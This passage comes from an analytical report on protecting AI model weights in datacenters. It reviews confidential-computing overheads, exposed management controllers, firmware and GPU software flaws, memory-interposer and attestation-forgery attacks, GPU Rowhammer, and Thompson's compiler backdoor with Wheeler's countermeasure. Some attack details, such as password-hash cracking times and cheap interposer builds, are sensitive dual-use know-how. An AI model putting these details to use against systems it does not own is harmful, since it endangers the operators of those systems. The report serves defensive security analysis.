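The problem should be smaller in an AI datacenter that buys thousands of identical racks. Its operator can approve a few versions and refuse to release keys to anything else. Apple does something similar for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from its customers' devices. Apple publishes every production version in a log that outsiders can check, and a device sends data only to servers whose measurements match the log. This makes it hard to run a secret version, but the published version may still have flaws.

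Hurst considers confidential computing a real improvement against curious administrators and ordinary software attacks, but only partial protection against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A cloud operator determined to break in has that access, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected machines and even from the fuses of one processor, so he prefers hardware "you own and operate". An AI company that uses confidential computing therefore still needs the guarded building of the SL5 design.

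### What it costs in speed and features

NVIDIA says in *Confidential AI Solutions* that companies can protect a model without changing its code and still run it at nearly full speed, but tests on Blackwell GPUs suggest that this often requires some tuning.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads run on one server with protection on and off. Yin and Wang made similar comparisons on newer B300 GPUs. The table gives the share of throughput lost in each comparison.

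| Workload | GPU | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a large model on 4 or 8 GPUs, tuned | B200 | About 1.5–3% |
| The same model on 8 GPUs with short answers | B200 | About 14% |
| Serving a small model on one GPU, standard software | B200 | 34–39% |
| Training on 8 GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |
| Serving several models at high load, standard settings | B300 | 13–28% |
| Serving at a limited request rate | B300 | 1% |

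Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. The delays come from communication, because every command to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured a delay of about 12 microseconds per command. In one of their tests, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a group removes most of this delay.

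Standard software also tries to copy data while the GPU is calculating, but protection forces many of these copies to wait. Yin and Wang found that turning off this overlap made protected serving faster, and for one model cut the loss from 21 percent to 9 percent of the best unprotected speed. They put the remaining slowdown from protection at about 1 percent, but that is relative to an unprotected server with the overlap also turned off. The 9 percent figure is more relevant to an operator deciding whether to adopt the technology, unless further tuning can recover the rest.

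Both pairs of authors work for companies in the confidential computing business, and most of Yin and Wang's results come from single runs. But both pairs also published the large losses with standard software, and both attribute them to communication.

Some features also become unavailable. NVLink switches can no longer send one message to several GPUs at once, and NVIDIA's profiling tools stop recording detailed GPU activity because the records could leak protected data. Loading a model also takes much longer without special software. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model with the standard loader, and 8 seconds with one they had adapted.

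These overheads seem acceptable for serving a valuable model. They are less certain for training, because Asad and Grunseid used only eight GPUs in one server and didn't measure traffic between servers, which a frontier training run depends on. If the overhead were 10 to 13 percent, a site with 100,000 GPUs would lose the equivalent of 10,000 to 13,000 of them.

Chip makers are working on faster connections, called Trusted I/O, that let an approved device read and write a VM's private memory directly, without the extra copying and software encryption. Gu and colleagues note that in Intel's version, the device must be included in the VM's trusted computing base. The GPU is already in it, but giving a network card the same access would put the card's firmware back into the base.

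## Flaws found in firmware, management controllers and GPU software

The series model needs a failure rate for each trusted part, but nobody has measured these rates. Published flaws are the closest evidence we have. They show that a server's lower layers fail regularly, but some flaws are much better evidence than others that these layers can't be hardened. A flaw that experts missed for 16 years is more worrying than a break-in through a factory password, which the owner could easily have prevented.

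Much of the evidence comes from Lava, runZero and Eclypsium, all of which sell security products and benefit when these layers look unsafe. The basic facts are probably right, because outsiders can repeat many of the scans and the affected vendors have confirmed some of the flaws these companies reported. Their choices of what to count and emphasize deserve more suspicion.

### How many management controllers are exposed

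Lava and runZero each counted the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that anyone on the internet could reach in 2026. A BMC can restart and reflash a server. Lava used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find BMCs that responded to IPMI, a common protocol for managing servers remotely. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*, 36,872 BMCs responded, and 24,650 of them sent data derived from a password before the requester had logged in.

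HD Moore, co-founder of runZero, presented larger scans at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August. In *Lights Out*, Moore (2026) started with 170,869 addresses, mostly from Shodan searches for many kinds of remote-management device. Of these, 126,151 responded, including 83,659 BMCs and 27,796 probable honeypots (decoys set up to attract attackers). He also gives figures from a second count, which Network World describes as combining Shodan with a search of the whole IPv4 internet for IPMI.

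| Count | Devices answering IPMI | Gave out password data |
|---|---|---|
| Lava | 36,872 | 24,650 |
| runZero, first count | 40,634 | 24,129 |
| runZero, second count | 50,945 | 23,288 |

The totals differ mainly because the companies searched in different ways and counted different things. runZero's total for all BMCs is more than twice Lava's because Lava left out the many BMCs that can be reached only through a web page or Redfish, a newer management interface. The counts of BMCs that gave out password data are within about 6 percent of each other, but they aren't independent because they all used Shodan.

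Moore also examined 130,448 devices on the internal networks of runZero's customers. Before his research, an attacker could have entered 8 percent of these without credentials, and the new flaws raised that to 29 percent. On the internet, the share rose from 2 to 23 percent. The DEF CON version of Moore's *Lights Out* also counts default and weak passwords, and in it the share rises from 12 to 30 percent on internal networks and from 8 to 21 percent on the internet.

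The internet rate looks lower partly because Moore counted the honeypots in the total but did not test them. If about 22 percent of the devices were honeypots, the rate for real devices would be about 29 percent, the same as on the internal networks.

Neither company measured how well AI datacenters protect their BMCs. A site that isolates its management network doesn't appear in an internet scan, so these scans mostly find sites that made mistakes. The internal sample is more relevant to an attacker who has already broken in, but runZero's customers aren't a random sample of companies, let alone of AI developers.

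### Password data that the protocol gives away

IPMI 2.0 requires the BMC to send a hash computed from the account's password before authenticating the user. An attacker can collect this hash and test password guesses against it on other machines, so the defender sees no failed logins. The researcher Dan Farmer made the problem public in 2013. It has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). In a notice reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, the server maker HPE tells customers, "There is no resolution to this issue", because the IPMI specification requires the BMC to send the hash.

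The leak's severity depends on the password. Lava judged that an attacker could recover about a third of the passwords using public word lists or predictable factory formats. Supermicro gives each newer server its own factory password of ten capital letters. Eight GPUs could try all 141 trillion or so possibilities in an estimated hour. At the same speed, trying every 16-character password of letters and digits would take tens of billions of years. Operators can make the leak almost harmless by using long random passwords, or avoid it by switching IPMI off, as Moore recommends.

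Many operators do neither. Moore found 694 HPE controllers still using their factory passwords, nearly all of them older models. Among the controllers whose password data he captured, 8.6 percent of the iLO 4 generation still had the factory password, compared with one of 4,185 in the next generation and none of 2,342 in the one after that. The figures for the newer generations may be too low, because Moore cautions that he never searched the full range of passwords those models use. Lava searched an eight-character HPE format in 32 seconds per captured code, so someone could probably check the full range quickly.

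Lava also tested two servers at a US company that rents out GPUs and whose published policy permits such tests. It recovered both factory passwords, stopped without logging in, and told the company, which closed the exposure. BTW Media notes that this is evidence about two systems, not about every Supermicro customer. Lava also found a ransom note on an exposed HPE login page, so someone had already broken into that system. Techzine reports that Lava's researchers don't claim this proves large-scale exploitation.

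### Coding errors in the controllers

Most of the new flaws Moore presented are programming mistakes. His team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, turned much of the code back into readable form, and used several AI models to help look for flaws. They tested possible flaws on emulated systems and nine physical servers, and documented 396 failed experiments. They confirmed 123 vulnerabilities and wrote 35 draft advisories for eight vendors.

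Moore rated nine of the 123 flaws critical, 14 high, and the other 100 medium or lower. Most of the flaws can be used only by someone who already has a valid login. But he also found four sequences of flaws, in three vendors' software, that could let an outsider without credentials gain administrator rights.

One of the flaws is in OpenBMC, the open-source code on which several companies build their controllers. It lets an attacker log in as any user. Network World reports that Supermicro's newest servers and NVIDIA's BlueField cards use OpenBMC, as do Intel and large cloud operators, including Google. NVIDIA also builds the GB200's BMC firmware on OpenBMC, so that rack may have had the flaw, depending on which parts of the code NVIDIA included and enabled.

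An attacker who takes over a BMC doesn't automatically control the server. Moore describes five steps, from opening a session to running code on the host, and found the last two hardest. Reading the host's memory was easy on HPE's older controllers but much harder on a newer controller chip, where memory protection on the host could sometimes prevent it. But an attacker can often change what the server boots, unless the root-of-trust chip or Secure Boot's signature check rejects it.

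The clearest evidence that attackers use such flaws comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) list of exploited vulnerabilities. In June 2025, CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, on which several server makers base their BMC firmware. The flaw had a severity score of 10.0 out of 10 and let a remote attacker bypass the login. According to Moore, it was the first BMC flaw on the list. Eclypsium had already reported other serious flaws in AMI's controller software, some of which let an attacker run code remotely without logging in.

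The first patch for a flaw doesn't always fix it. In 2025, researchers at the security company Binarly got around an earlier patch for Supermicro's BMCs and found another flaw, according to heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*. An attacker could use the flaws to leave a permanent backdoor. In 2026, Cisco disclosed a flaw in its management controllers that let an outsider change any user's password, including an administrator's. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* lists its severity as 9.8.

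The amount of code makes further flaws likely. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) counts 8.9 million lines of C in one BMC's bootloader, kernel and libraries. That is more than the 8 million lines estimated earlier for a server's main public software, even though the BMC does not run the model.

Attackers may also reach a BMC through the software that manages it. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a tool that installs software on physical servers. A user who was allowed only to deploy a server could send commands to its BMC. Isolating the management network doesn't prevent this, because Ironic has to be connected to that network.

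### A 16-year-old flaw in boot firmware

In October 2026, the developers of EDK II, the public code behind most UEFI boot firmware, disclosed a flaw with a severity of 9.5. Alex Matrosov, by then at Anthropic, and Dan Holmes of Google had found it in the code that lets a server boot over the network. An attacker who sends the server a malicious message at the right moment can run code with the processor's highest privileges, before Secure Boot takes effect. Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026) reports that practically all independent makers of boot firmware use the code, as does Microsoft's hardened version of it.

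The flaw is hard to exploit. It works only while a server is booting over the network, which gives an attacker only a few moments (Harper, 2026, *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*). The attacker generally needs some control over the local network and must adapt the attack to each model, firmware version and configuration, according to TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II*. The attacker's code runs only once, but it can install something permanent.

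These limits are less reassuring for an AI datacenter than for an office. Large sites use network booting to install and restore servers without sending a technician to each one, and an attacker would have much less work adapting the attack when thousands of racks are identical. The GB200's boot firmware also builds on EDK II. An operator who doesn't need network booting can switch it off.

After researchers disclosed the PixieFail flaws in the same network-boot code in 2024, several projects tested that code with large numbers of malformed inputs and evidently missed this flaw. That supports the pessimists, though less strongly than if the projects had reviewed all the code line by line and still missed it.

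Other recent boot flaws undermine the checks that operators rely on. The Hacker News' *New UEFI Flaw Enables Early-Boot DMA Attacks* (2025) describes boards from four makers whose firmware reported that memory protection was on when it had never been enabled. An attacker needed physical access to plug in a malicious device, and most of the affected boards were for desktop computers.

Secure Boot can also accept old code with known flaws, because the code's signature is still valid. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, covers bootloaders of this kind in *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026). The remedy is to add the old programs to a list of forbidden software on every machine. A server with fully updated firmware can therefore still be vulnerable if nobody has updated its list.

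### Flaws in GPU software

NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter is a monitoring tool that publishes data such as a GPU's temperature and workload. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that Lava ran four scans between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the tool to the internet with no login. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organizations and reported data on more than 12,000 GPUs.

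About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging functions. An outsider could use these to crash the tool by exhausting its memory, and perhaps to slow down training or inference on the same machine. Lava first blamed the operators for the exposure, but then reproduced it with NVIDIA's unmodified container. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity at 8.2, and current versions disable the debugging functions by default.

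This flaw affects availability and doesn't expose the weights. But some exposed monitoring tools also revealed exact firmware and software versions, which help an attacker choose other flaws to exploit. At the GPU cloud provider Voltage Park, customers had set up all of the exposed DCGM Exporters themselves, so securing the provider's own systems would not have removed the exposed servers from its datacenter.

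Flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, are more dangerous for secrecy. In 2024, the security company Wiz found one, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that let a malicious container reach the host's files and possibly the data of other customers on the same machine. NVIDIA released a fix in under four weeks, but it was incomplete, and NVIDIA released another in early 2025. Later that year, Wiz reported a different flaw that let containers escape to the host, also rated 9.0.

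NVIDIA also publishes fixes for flaws in its GPU drivers several times a year. To exploit most of these flaws, an attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. That access is hard to get at a site that runs only its owner's approved code, but every customer of a shared GPU server has it.

### Changing a model's answers

In October 2026, NVIDIA and Eclypsium demonstrated an attack on integrity. Garland (2026) writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that it showed how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without being visible to traditional security controls. Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN, in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, that such a hack could make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers.

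The demonstration shows what an attacker can do after compromising the infrastructure, so it isn't evidence of how hard that compromise is. The basic result also follows from the definition of a trusted part. The more important point is that ordinary security tools might not detect the attack, because they mostly run in or above the operating system and can't monitor much of what happens below it.

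An operator might still detect the change through attestation, or by sending the same questions to a separately managed copy of the model and comparing the answers. The demonstration doesn't show that anyone has done this to a real service. Eclypsium sells tools for checking firmware and hardware, so it has an interest in the result. NVIDIA has less obvious reasons to advertise weaknesses in AI infrastructure, so its participation makes the result somewhat more credible.

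### How long repairs take

Firmware fixes often pass through several companies. For the EDK II flaw, the public project must correct its code, firmware suppliers must adopt the correction, server makers must test and release their own versions, and operators must install them. Matrosov and Holmes had planned to keep the flaw private until January 2027 so vendors could prepare. But AMI publicly posted a proposed fix in September, as Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs* reports. The project adopted a fix on October 15 and published its warning a week later. According to TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable*, securing most servers could take months, although nobody seems to have exploited the flaw yet.

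| Flaw | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| IPMI password data | 7.5 | None since 2013; operators can switch IPMI off |
| AMI controller login | 10.0 | Fix in March 2025; CISA listed the flaw as exploited in June |
| EDK II network boot | 9.5 | Shared code fixed in October 2026; server updates may take months |
| OpenBMC login | Critical | runZero published the flaw about six weeks after its August talks |
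| NVIDIA monitoring tool | 8.2 | NVIDIA published its bulletin in July 2026, after scans from March to May |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit (2024) | 9.0 | First fix in under four weeks, but incomplete |

In another case, CERT/CC notified the board maker GIGABYTE of a Secure Boot bypass on April 8, 2026, and GIGABYTE planned to release its update before July 14, about 14 weeks later. These dates mostly show when a fix became available, but security depends more on when operators installed it, which the dates don't show.

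A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose attackers learn of a serious, reachable flaw in a site's firmware λ times a year, at random, and the site takes T years to repair each one. The share of the time that at least one known flaw is open is then

1 − e^(−λT)

With two flaws a year and 100 days for each repair, the site is open to attack 42 percent of the time. If repairs take 10 days, this falls to 5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but an operator can probably gain a lot from faster repairs even if flaws keep appearing at the same rate. The model also has a gap, because it counts time from when a flaw becomes known to attackers. If a state finds one in secret, T could be years.

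### What the causes suggest

| Cause | Examples | View it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | BMCs and monitoring tools open to the internet | A large effort can make the site secure enough |
| Weak settings | Factory passwords, logins with an empty username | A large effort can make the site secure enough |
| Coding errors | EDK II, AMI, OpenBMC, Container Toolkit | The site cannot be fully hardened |
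| Protocol design | IPMI password data | The trusted base should be smaller |

A lot of the alarming numbers come from exposed systems and weak settings. Operators could fix most of these problems with existing tools, so they are weak evidence that hardening is impossible. Organizations have known about them since 2013 and still haven't fixed them, which is a reasonable argument for pessimism about ordinary companies, but a company protecting a frontier model has much more to lose.

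The coding errors are harder to dismiss, because new ones keep appearing in code that experts have already examined. It is therefore very doubtful that anyone can remove all the flaws from today's firmware. But it doesn't follow that an attacker could use those flaws to steal the weights from a site with an isolated management network, signed firmware and tightly limited outbound traffic. Some of the errors are also a reason to shrink the trusted base. For example, an operator who removes network booting no longer has to worry about flaws in that code.

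The IPMI leak is the strongest argument for removing a part instead of repairing it. The protocol requires the leak, so no update can fix it, but an operator can stop using IPMI. Switching it off reduces the problem but doesn't end it, because Redfish has had serious flaws too, including the AMI one.

Evidence from well-run sites is lacking. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, reports that it quickly fixed one BMC flaw with its supplier Quanta and was extending signature checks to its BMC firmware. NVIDIA's own security team examined BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits, which the company could use to check its products and patches. Both examples suggest that capable companies can find and fix these flaws, but they are the companies' own accounts and don't show how many flaws remained.

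A better test would give skilled attackers a foothold on the management networks of several well-defended AI datacenters and ask them to reach the weights or alter a model. Even if 20 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The testers would also have to be as capable as the states the datacenters are meant to stop, as in Nevo's proposal for quarterly test attacks by US intelligence agencies.

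How the testers got in would matter as much as how often they succeeded. If they mostly relied on forgotten passwords and missing updates, more effort would probably help a lot. The case that these layers can't be hardened would be much stronger if testers kept finding new coding errors at sites that had already done everything Moore and others recommend.

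## Attacks on the hardware that isolates workloads

Confidential computing should keep many of these flaws from exposing the weights. If the isolation works, an attacker who takes over the host operating system, the hypervisor or the BMC still cannot read a protected virtual machine (VM). Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the processor's part of this protection. They have found fewer flaws in NVIDIA's part, but they can also inspect much less of it.

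### Tapping the memory

A server usually keeps its working data in removable memory modules. With confidential computing, tapping the wires to a module should reveal only encrypted data. In 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot. The interposers in the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the third, TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 memory.

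| Attack | Processors | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Keys that sign attestation reports for SGX |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Data from protected memory, and on Intel the ability to change it |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys for SGX and TDX; a program's signing keys from a protected AMD VM |

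SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole VM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected by the newest attack.

All three attacks exploit the fact that these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone watching the wires can't simply decrypt it, but can recognize repeated values and sometimes work out a secret from them. An attacker who can also interfere with the wires may be able to carry out a replay, putting back an old value that the processor then accepts as current.

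Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had a better design, which varied the encryption with every write. But Chuang and colleagues note that it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version was meant to cover a terabyte. Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts and think a hobbyist could do the same. The lower price probably matters most for criminals and disgruntled employees, since a state with $1 billion for one operation could already afford the expensive version. A state's main difficulty is getting someone to the server to install the board. TEE.fail also requires control of the host's operating system.

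Patches for one attack of this kind haven't prevented the next. SecurityWeek reports that an earlier attack, BadRAM, broke AMD's protection with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded with firmware defenses. *Past the Perimeter* (Van Bulck, 2026) explains that Battering RAM defeats those too, because it starts interfering only once the machine is running.

### What a stolen attestation key does

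The key service relies on attestation reports, which on Intel hardware depend on an Intel-certified key in each processor. TEE.fail extracted this key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign reports for protected VMs that didn't exist. WireTap had already done something similar with SGX. The researchers said an attacker could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code without SGX's protection (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

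An attacker could use a forged attestation report to get the weights' decryption key sent to a machine with no protection, without exploiting any flaw in the model, the GPU or the key service.

The theft also undermines trust in the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own. They ran an unprotected chatbot interface and programming tool that both appeared to pass NVIDIA's checks. NVIDIA's report shows only that a genuine GPU is in protected mode somewhere. The customer relies on software inside the protected VM to confirm that this GPU is the one doing the work, and on the processor's report to confirm that the software is genuine. If the processor's report is false, the customer can't confirm that the GPU in NVIDIA's report is running the workload.

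Better protection for attestation keys wouldn't prevent all such attacks. The team also attacked Secret, a blockchain system whose machines all share one master key, and obtained that key through a single machine without using Intel's attestation key. If every server in an AI datacenter had the same decryption key for the weights, an attacker could likewise obtain it through one server.

As with other tampering, the risk grows with the number of machines. Suppose a site has 50,000 processors, each with a one in a million chance per year of being tapped unnoticed. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one processor is tapped unnoticed is about 5 percent a year. At one in 100,000 per processor, it rises to 39 percent.

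### Attacks that need only software

In 2026, researchers showed that an attacker can forge AMD's reports without opening the server. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. AMD had designed SEV-SNP so that an attacker who breaks old firmware can't pose as a machine with new firmware. Each chip has a secret root value, and the secret for firmware version v, on a scale from 0 to 255, is roughly

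s(v) = H^(255 − v)(root)

This means applying a function H to the root value 255 − v times. H is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Firmware at version 10 can therefore calculate the secret for version 9 by applying H once more, but can't work backwards to the secret for version 11. (AMD repeats this for several layers of firmware.)

Shen and Qin got the root value itself by combining a firmware flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 with a gap in the protection of the chip's fuses. Anyone who has the root value can calculate the secret for every version and forge a report showing that the firmware is fully updated. An update presumably can't restore trust in a chip once someone has its root value. Shen and Qin don't claim to have broken later generations.

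The attack also puts the BMC back in the trusted base for secrecy, after confidential computing had seemed to mostly remove it. The attack requires control of the host and a way to replace the firmware stored on the server's board, which Shen and Qin replaced through the BMC. An attacker who controls both the host and the BMC of a Milan server can therefore forge the report the customer relies on.

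Other attacks also need only software. *πCreds* (2026) cites work in which a malicious hypervisor gained read and write access to VMs protected by Intel's TDX. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted memory. Software flaws are less of a long-term problem than the memory design because makers can fix many of them with updates, provided that operators install the updates before attackers use the flaws.

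### What outsiders found in NVIDIA's isolation

Gu and colleagues identified six paths on which data moves between a protected VM and an H100. They reported at least minor findings on five and couldn't judge the sixth, the closed CUDA path.

On the command path, NVIDIA encrypts the contents of each command but not the data that tracks its place in the queue. An attacker on the host can't read the commands, but might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. The signals that confirm GPU memory has been erased are also unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with them. On another path, transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones, and this difference could reveal how much data is moving.

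None of these findings would give an attacker the weights. The command queue is the most worrying for integrity, but Gu and colleagues didn't show that it could be used to change a model's answers. They recommended encrypting the queue data as well and making transfer times less revealing. They tested one GPU at a time, so their results don't show how well the protection works when a frontier model runs on many GPUs.

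We can't tell from this whether NVIDIA's isolation is stronger than Intel's and AMD's. Researchers have studied those two companies' processors for years and found many flaws, while NVIDIA's system is newer and harder to inspect.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of a memory chip so intensively that bits flip in neighboring rows, which may belong to another program. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used the attack to flip eight bits in the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. In the worst case, one flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

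One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store numbers. In a common 16-bit format, changing the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 would become about 655 and could overwhelm the other weights in its part of the model.

The team found no bit flips on an A100, a datacenter GPU with a different type of memory (HBM), or on an RTX 3080, a gaming card. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors, stopped the attack on the A6000. ECC slowed AI workloads by up to 10 percent and used about 6 percent of the memory. In 2026, researchers extended the method with attacks called GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. On cards with GDDR6 memory, they altered the tables that control which parts of the GPU's memory each program can use, and used this access to take control of the host computer.

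These attacks are a bigger concern for shared workstation cards than for a frontier AI cluster, because the attacker has to run a program on the same GPU and datacenter GPUs normally have ECC switched on. But ECC typically corrects one wrong bit in a group and detects two, so an attacker who could flip three or more might get past it. A drop in a model's accuracy to 0.1 percent would also be easy to notice. A subtle change to the model's behavior would be harder to notice, but also harder to achieve.

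### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD both reply that they don't promise to prevent physical attacks. Intel says that its memory encryption doesn't provide integrity or replay protection against physical attackers, and that it stated these limits in 2021. It didn't plan to issue a CVE (the standard public identifier for a flaw) for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans to mitigate TEE.fail.

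The researchers answer that many customers use confidential computing because they don't want to trust whoever runs the machine. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says that attackers could reach the hardware through datacenter maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace. Van Bulck adds that confidential computing promised protection from some physical threats, including snooping on the memory wires.

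The makers' position is consistent and stated in the technical documents, but it excludes the attackers who matter most at SL5. A state can recruit a technician, or order a cloud company under its jurisdiction to cooperate. A company that chose confidential computing to protect its weights from such a state would be relying on protection that Intel and AMD never promised.

NVIDIA's broader threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes an attacker with physical access who taps the link between processor and GPU or removes the GPU from the server. It excludes opening the chip package, which could easily destroy the chip. But before the decrypted weights reach an H100, they pass through the VM's memory, where only the processor protects them. An attacker would probably tap that memory rather than try to open a GPU.

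### Why buildings and chips depend on each other

The processor's isolation depends on a guarded building to keep interposers away from the memory. The isolation is still necessary because guards can't stop a remote administrator or a compromised hypervisor from reading a server's memory.

The key service must check that a processor is one of those in the building. If it accepts any genuine, updated Intel processor, an attacker can buy one, extract its key off-site and pose as a server in the building. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping an approved list of individual processors in secure locations, and some blockchain systems have begun to do this. Intel says owners can use the certificates in attestation to show which machines they control. The list then becomes part of the trusted base, because anyone who can add to it could add an attacker's processor.

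The building's security and the chip's isolation therefore shouldn't count as independent layers against someone who can physically reach the server. If an intruder who gets past the building's security can also defeat the chip's isolation, the isolation doesn't lower the risk. The isolation does protect against remote attackers, whom the building does little to stop.

### What would settle the question

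An independent review of NVIDIA's GPU firmware and closed CUDA software would do the most to reduce the unknowns. Reviewers would need the source code and permission to publish serious findings. Google's security teams published similar reviews of AMD's secure processor in 2022 and Intel's TDX in 2023. Shen and Qin's later results on AMD suggest that a single review isn't enough.

Processors would also need memory encryption that produces new ciphertext on every write and detects replays. Intel offers an integrity mode on some recent Xeons that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode wouldn't stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic, because such an attacker changes nothing in memory. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update can fix the encryption in current processors, and as of 2026 *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust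 hardware fix.

Full protection takes extra memory because the processor has to store a counter and a check value for each block of memory. If every 64-byte block needed 16 extra bytes, for example, a terabyte of protected memory would require another 250 gigabytes. The processor would also have to protect the counters from replay, which takes time. An AI company might accept this overhead for the servers that handle its weights, even if most cloud customers wouldn't.

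Finally, makers would have to include physical attacks in their threat models and state how much time, skill and equipment their isolation should withstand. Outside laboratories could then test that claim on complete racks, with the same access a technician has. If several teams as capable as the expected attackers failed to extract a key or read the weights, an operator would have a much better reason to leave the host and its technicians out of the trusted base for secrecy.

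## Whether suppliers and build systems can be checked

A review of NVIDIA's source code would help a buyer only if the firmware and chips in the buyer's racks came from the reviewed design. Compilers, build machines, a foundry, several assembly plants and a lot of shipping stand between the design and the rack. Someone can alter the firmware or chips at one of these stages without changing the reviewed source code.

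### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the problem for software in his Turing Award lecture. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes a compromised compiler that leaves no trace in any source code. It works like this:

1. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C, so programmers make each new version by running the old compiler on the new source code.
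2. A compiler can therefore pass on information that its source code no longer contains. Thompson's harmless example is the symbol for a vertical tab. A programmer writes its numeric code, 11, into the source once and compiles it. The next version of the source can use the symbol instead of the number, because the compiler now knows what it means.
3. Thompson altered the compiler so that it recognized the source code of the Unix login program and added a secret password that worked for every account.
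4. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. He therefore added another change, which recognized the source code of the compiler itself and inserted both changes into the new compiler.
5. He compiled the altered source once and then deleted both changes from it. From then on, the clean source produced a compromised compiler every time.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He used a compiler to show this but could have used an assembler or a processor's microcode, and he thought changes at lower levels would be harder to detect.

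The trick is somewhat fragile because the compiler has to recognize the programs it is meant to alter, and those programs change over time. An attacker can compensate by planting several modifications that are triggered by different things.

### Wheeler's answer

For a long time many people thought that nobody could detect such an attack. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed that a second, unrelated compiler is enough to expose it. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, s is its published source code, and T is the unrelated compiler. If c(s, X) means the program that results from compiling s with X, the test is

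stage 1 = c(s, T)

stage 2 = c(s, stage 1)

and the tester then checks whether stage 2 is identical to A, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will almost certainly differ from A, because two compilers rarely produce the same machine code. But if A is honest, both programs come from the same source and should behave in the same way. Given s as input, they should produce the same output. A reproduces itself, so stage 2 should be a copy of A. If A contains Thompson's changes and T doesn't, the copies differ. (This is the simple case, in which the compiler's makers compiled it with itself. Wheeler's general version also covers compilers built with an older or different one.)

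Wheeler proved the method correct from stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that was deliberately corrupted. The assumptions matter a lot in practice:

- T, and the machines that run the test, must not contain a hidden change that affects this result. They can be slow, buggy or even malicious in other ways.
- T must be able to compile s and must interpret the language as s requires.
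- The compiler must give the same output every time it gets the same input.
- The tester needs the source code and a reliable way to compare the files.

An attacker can beat the test by planting the same change in T. But the defender can choose T late, keep the choice secret, or write a simple compiler just for this purpose. The attacker would then have to corrupt every plausible candidate in advance, so the defender has the easier job, which is rare in computer security.

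A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, which somebody still has to read. Buyers also can't run the test on closed software, such as the closed parts of NVIDIA's GPU compiler, though NVIDIA could.

### How attackers got into SolarWinds, xz and LiteLLM

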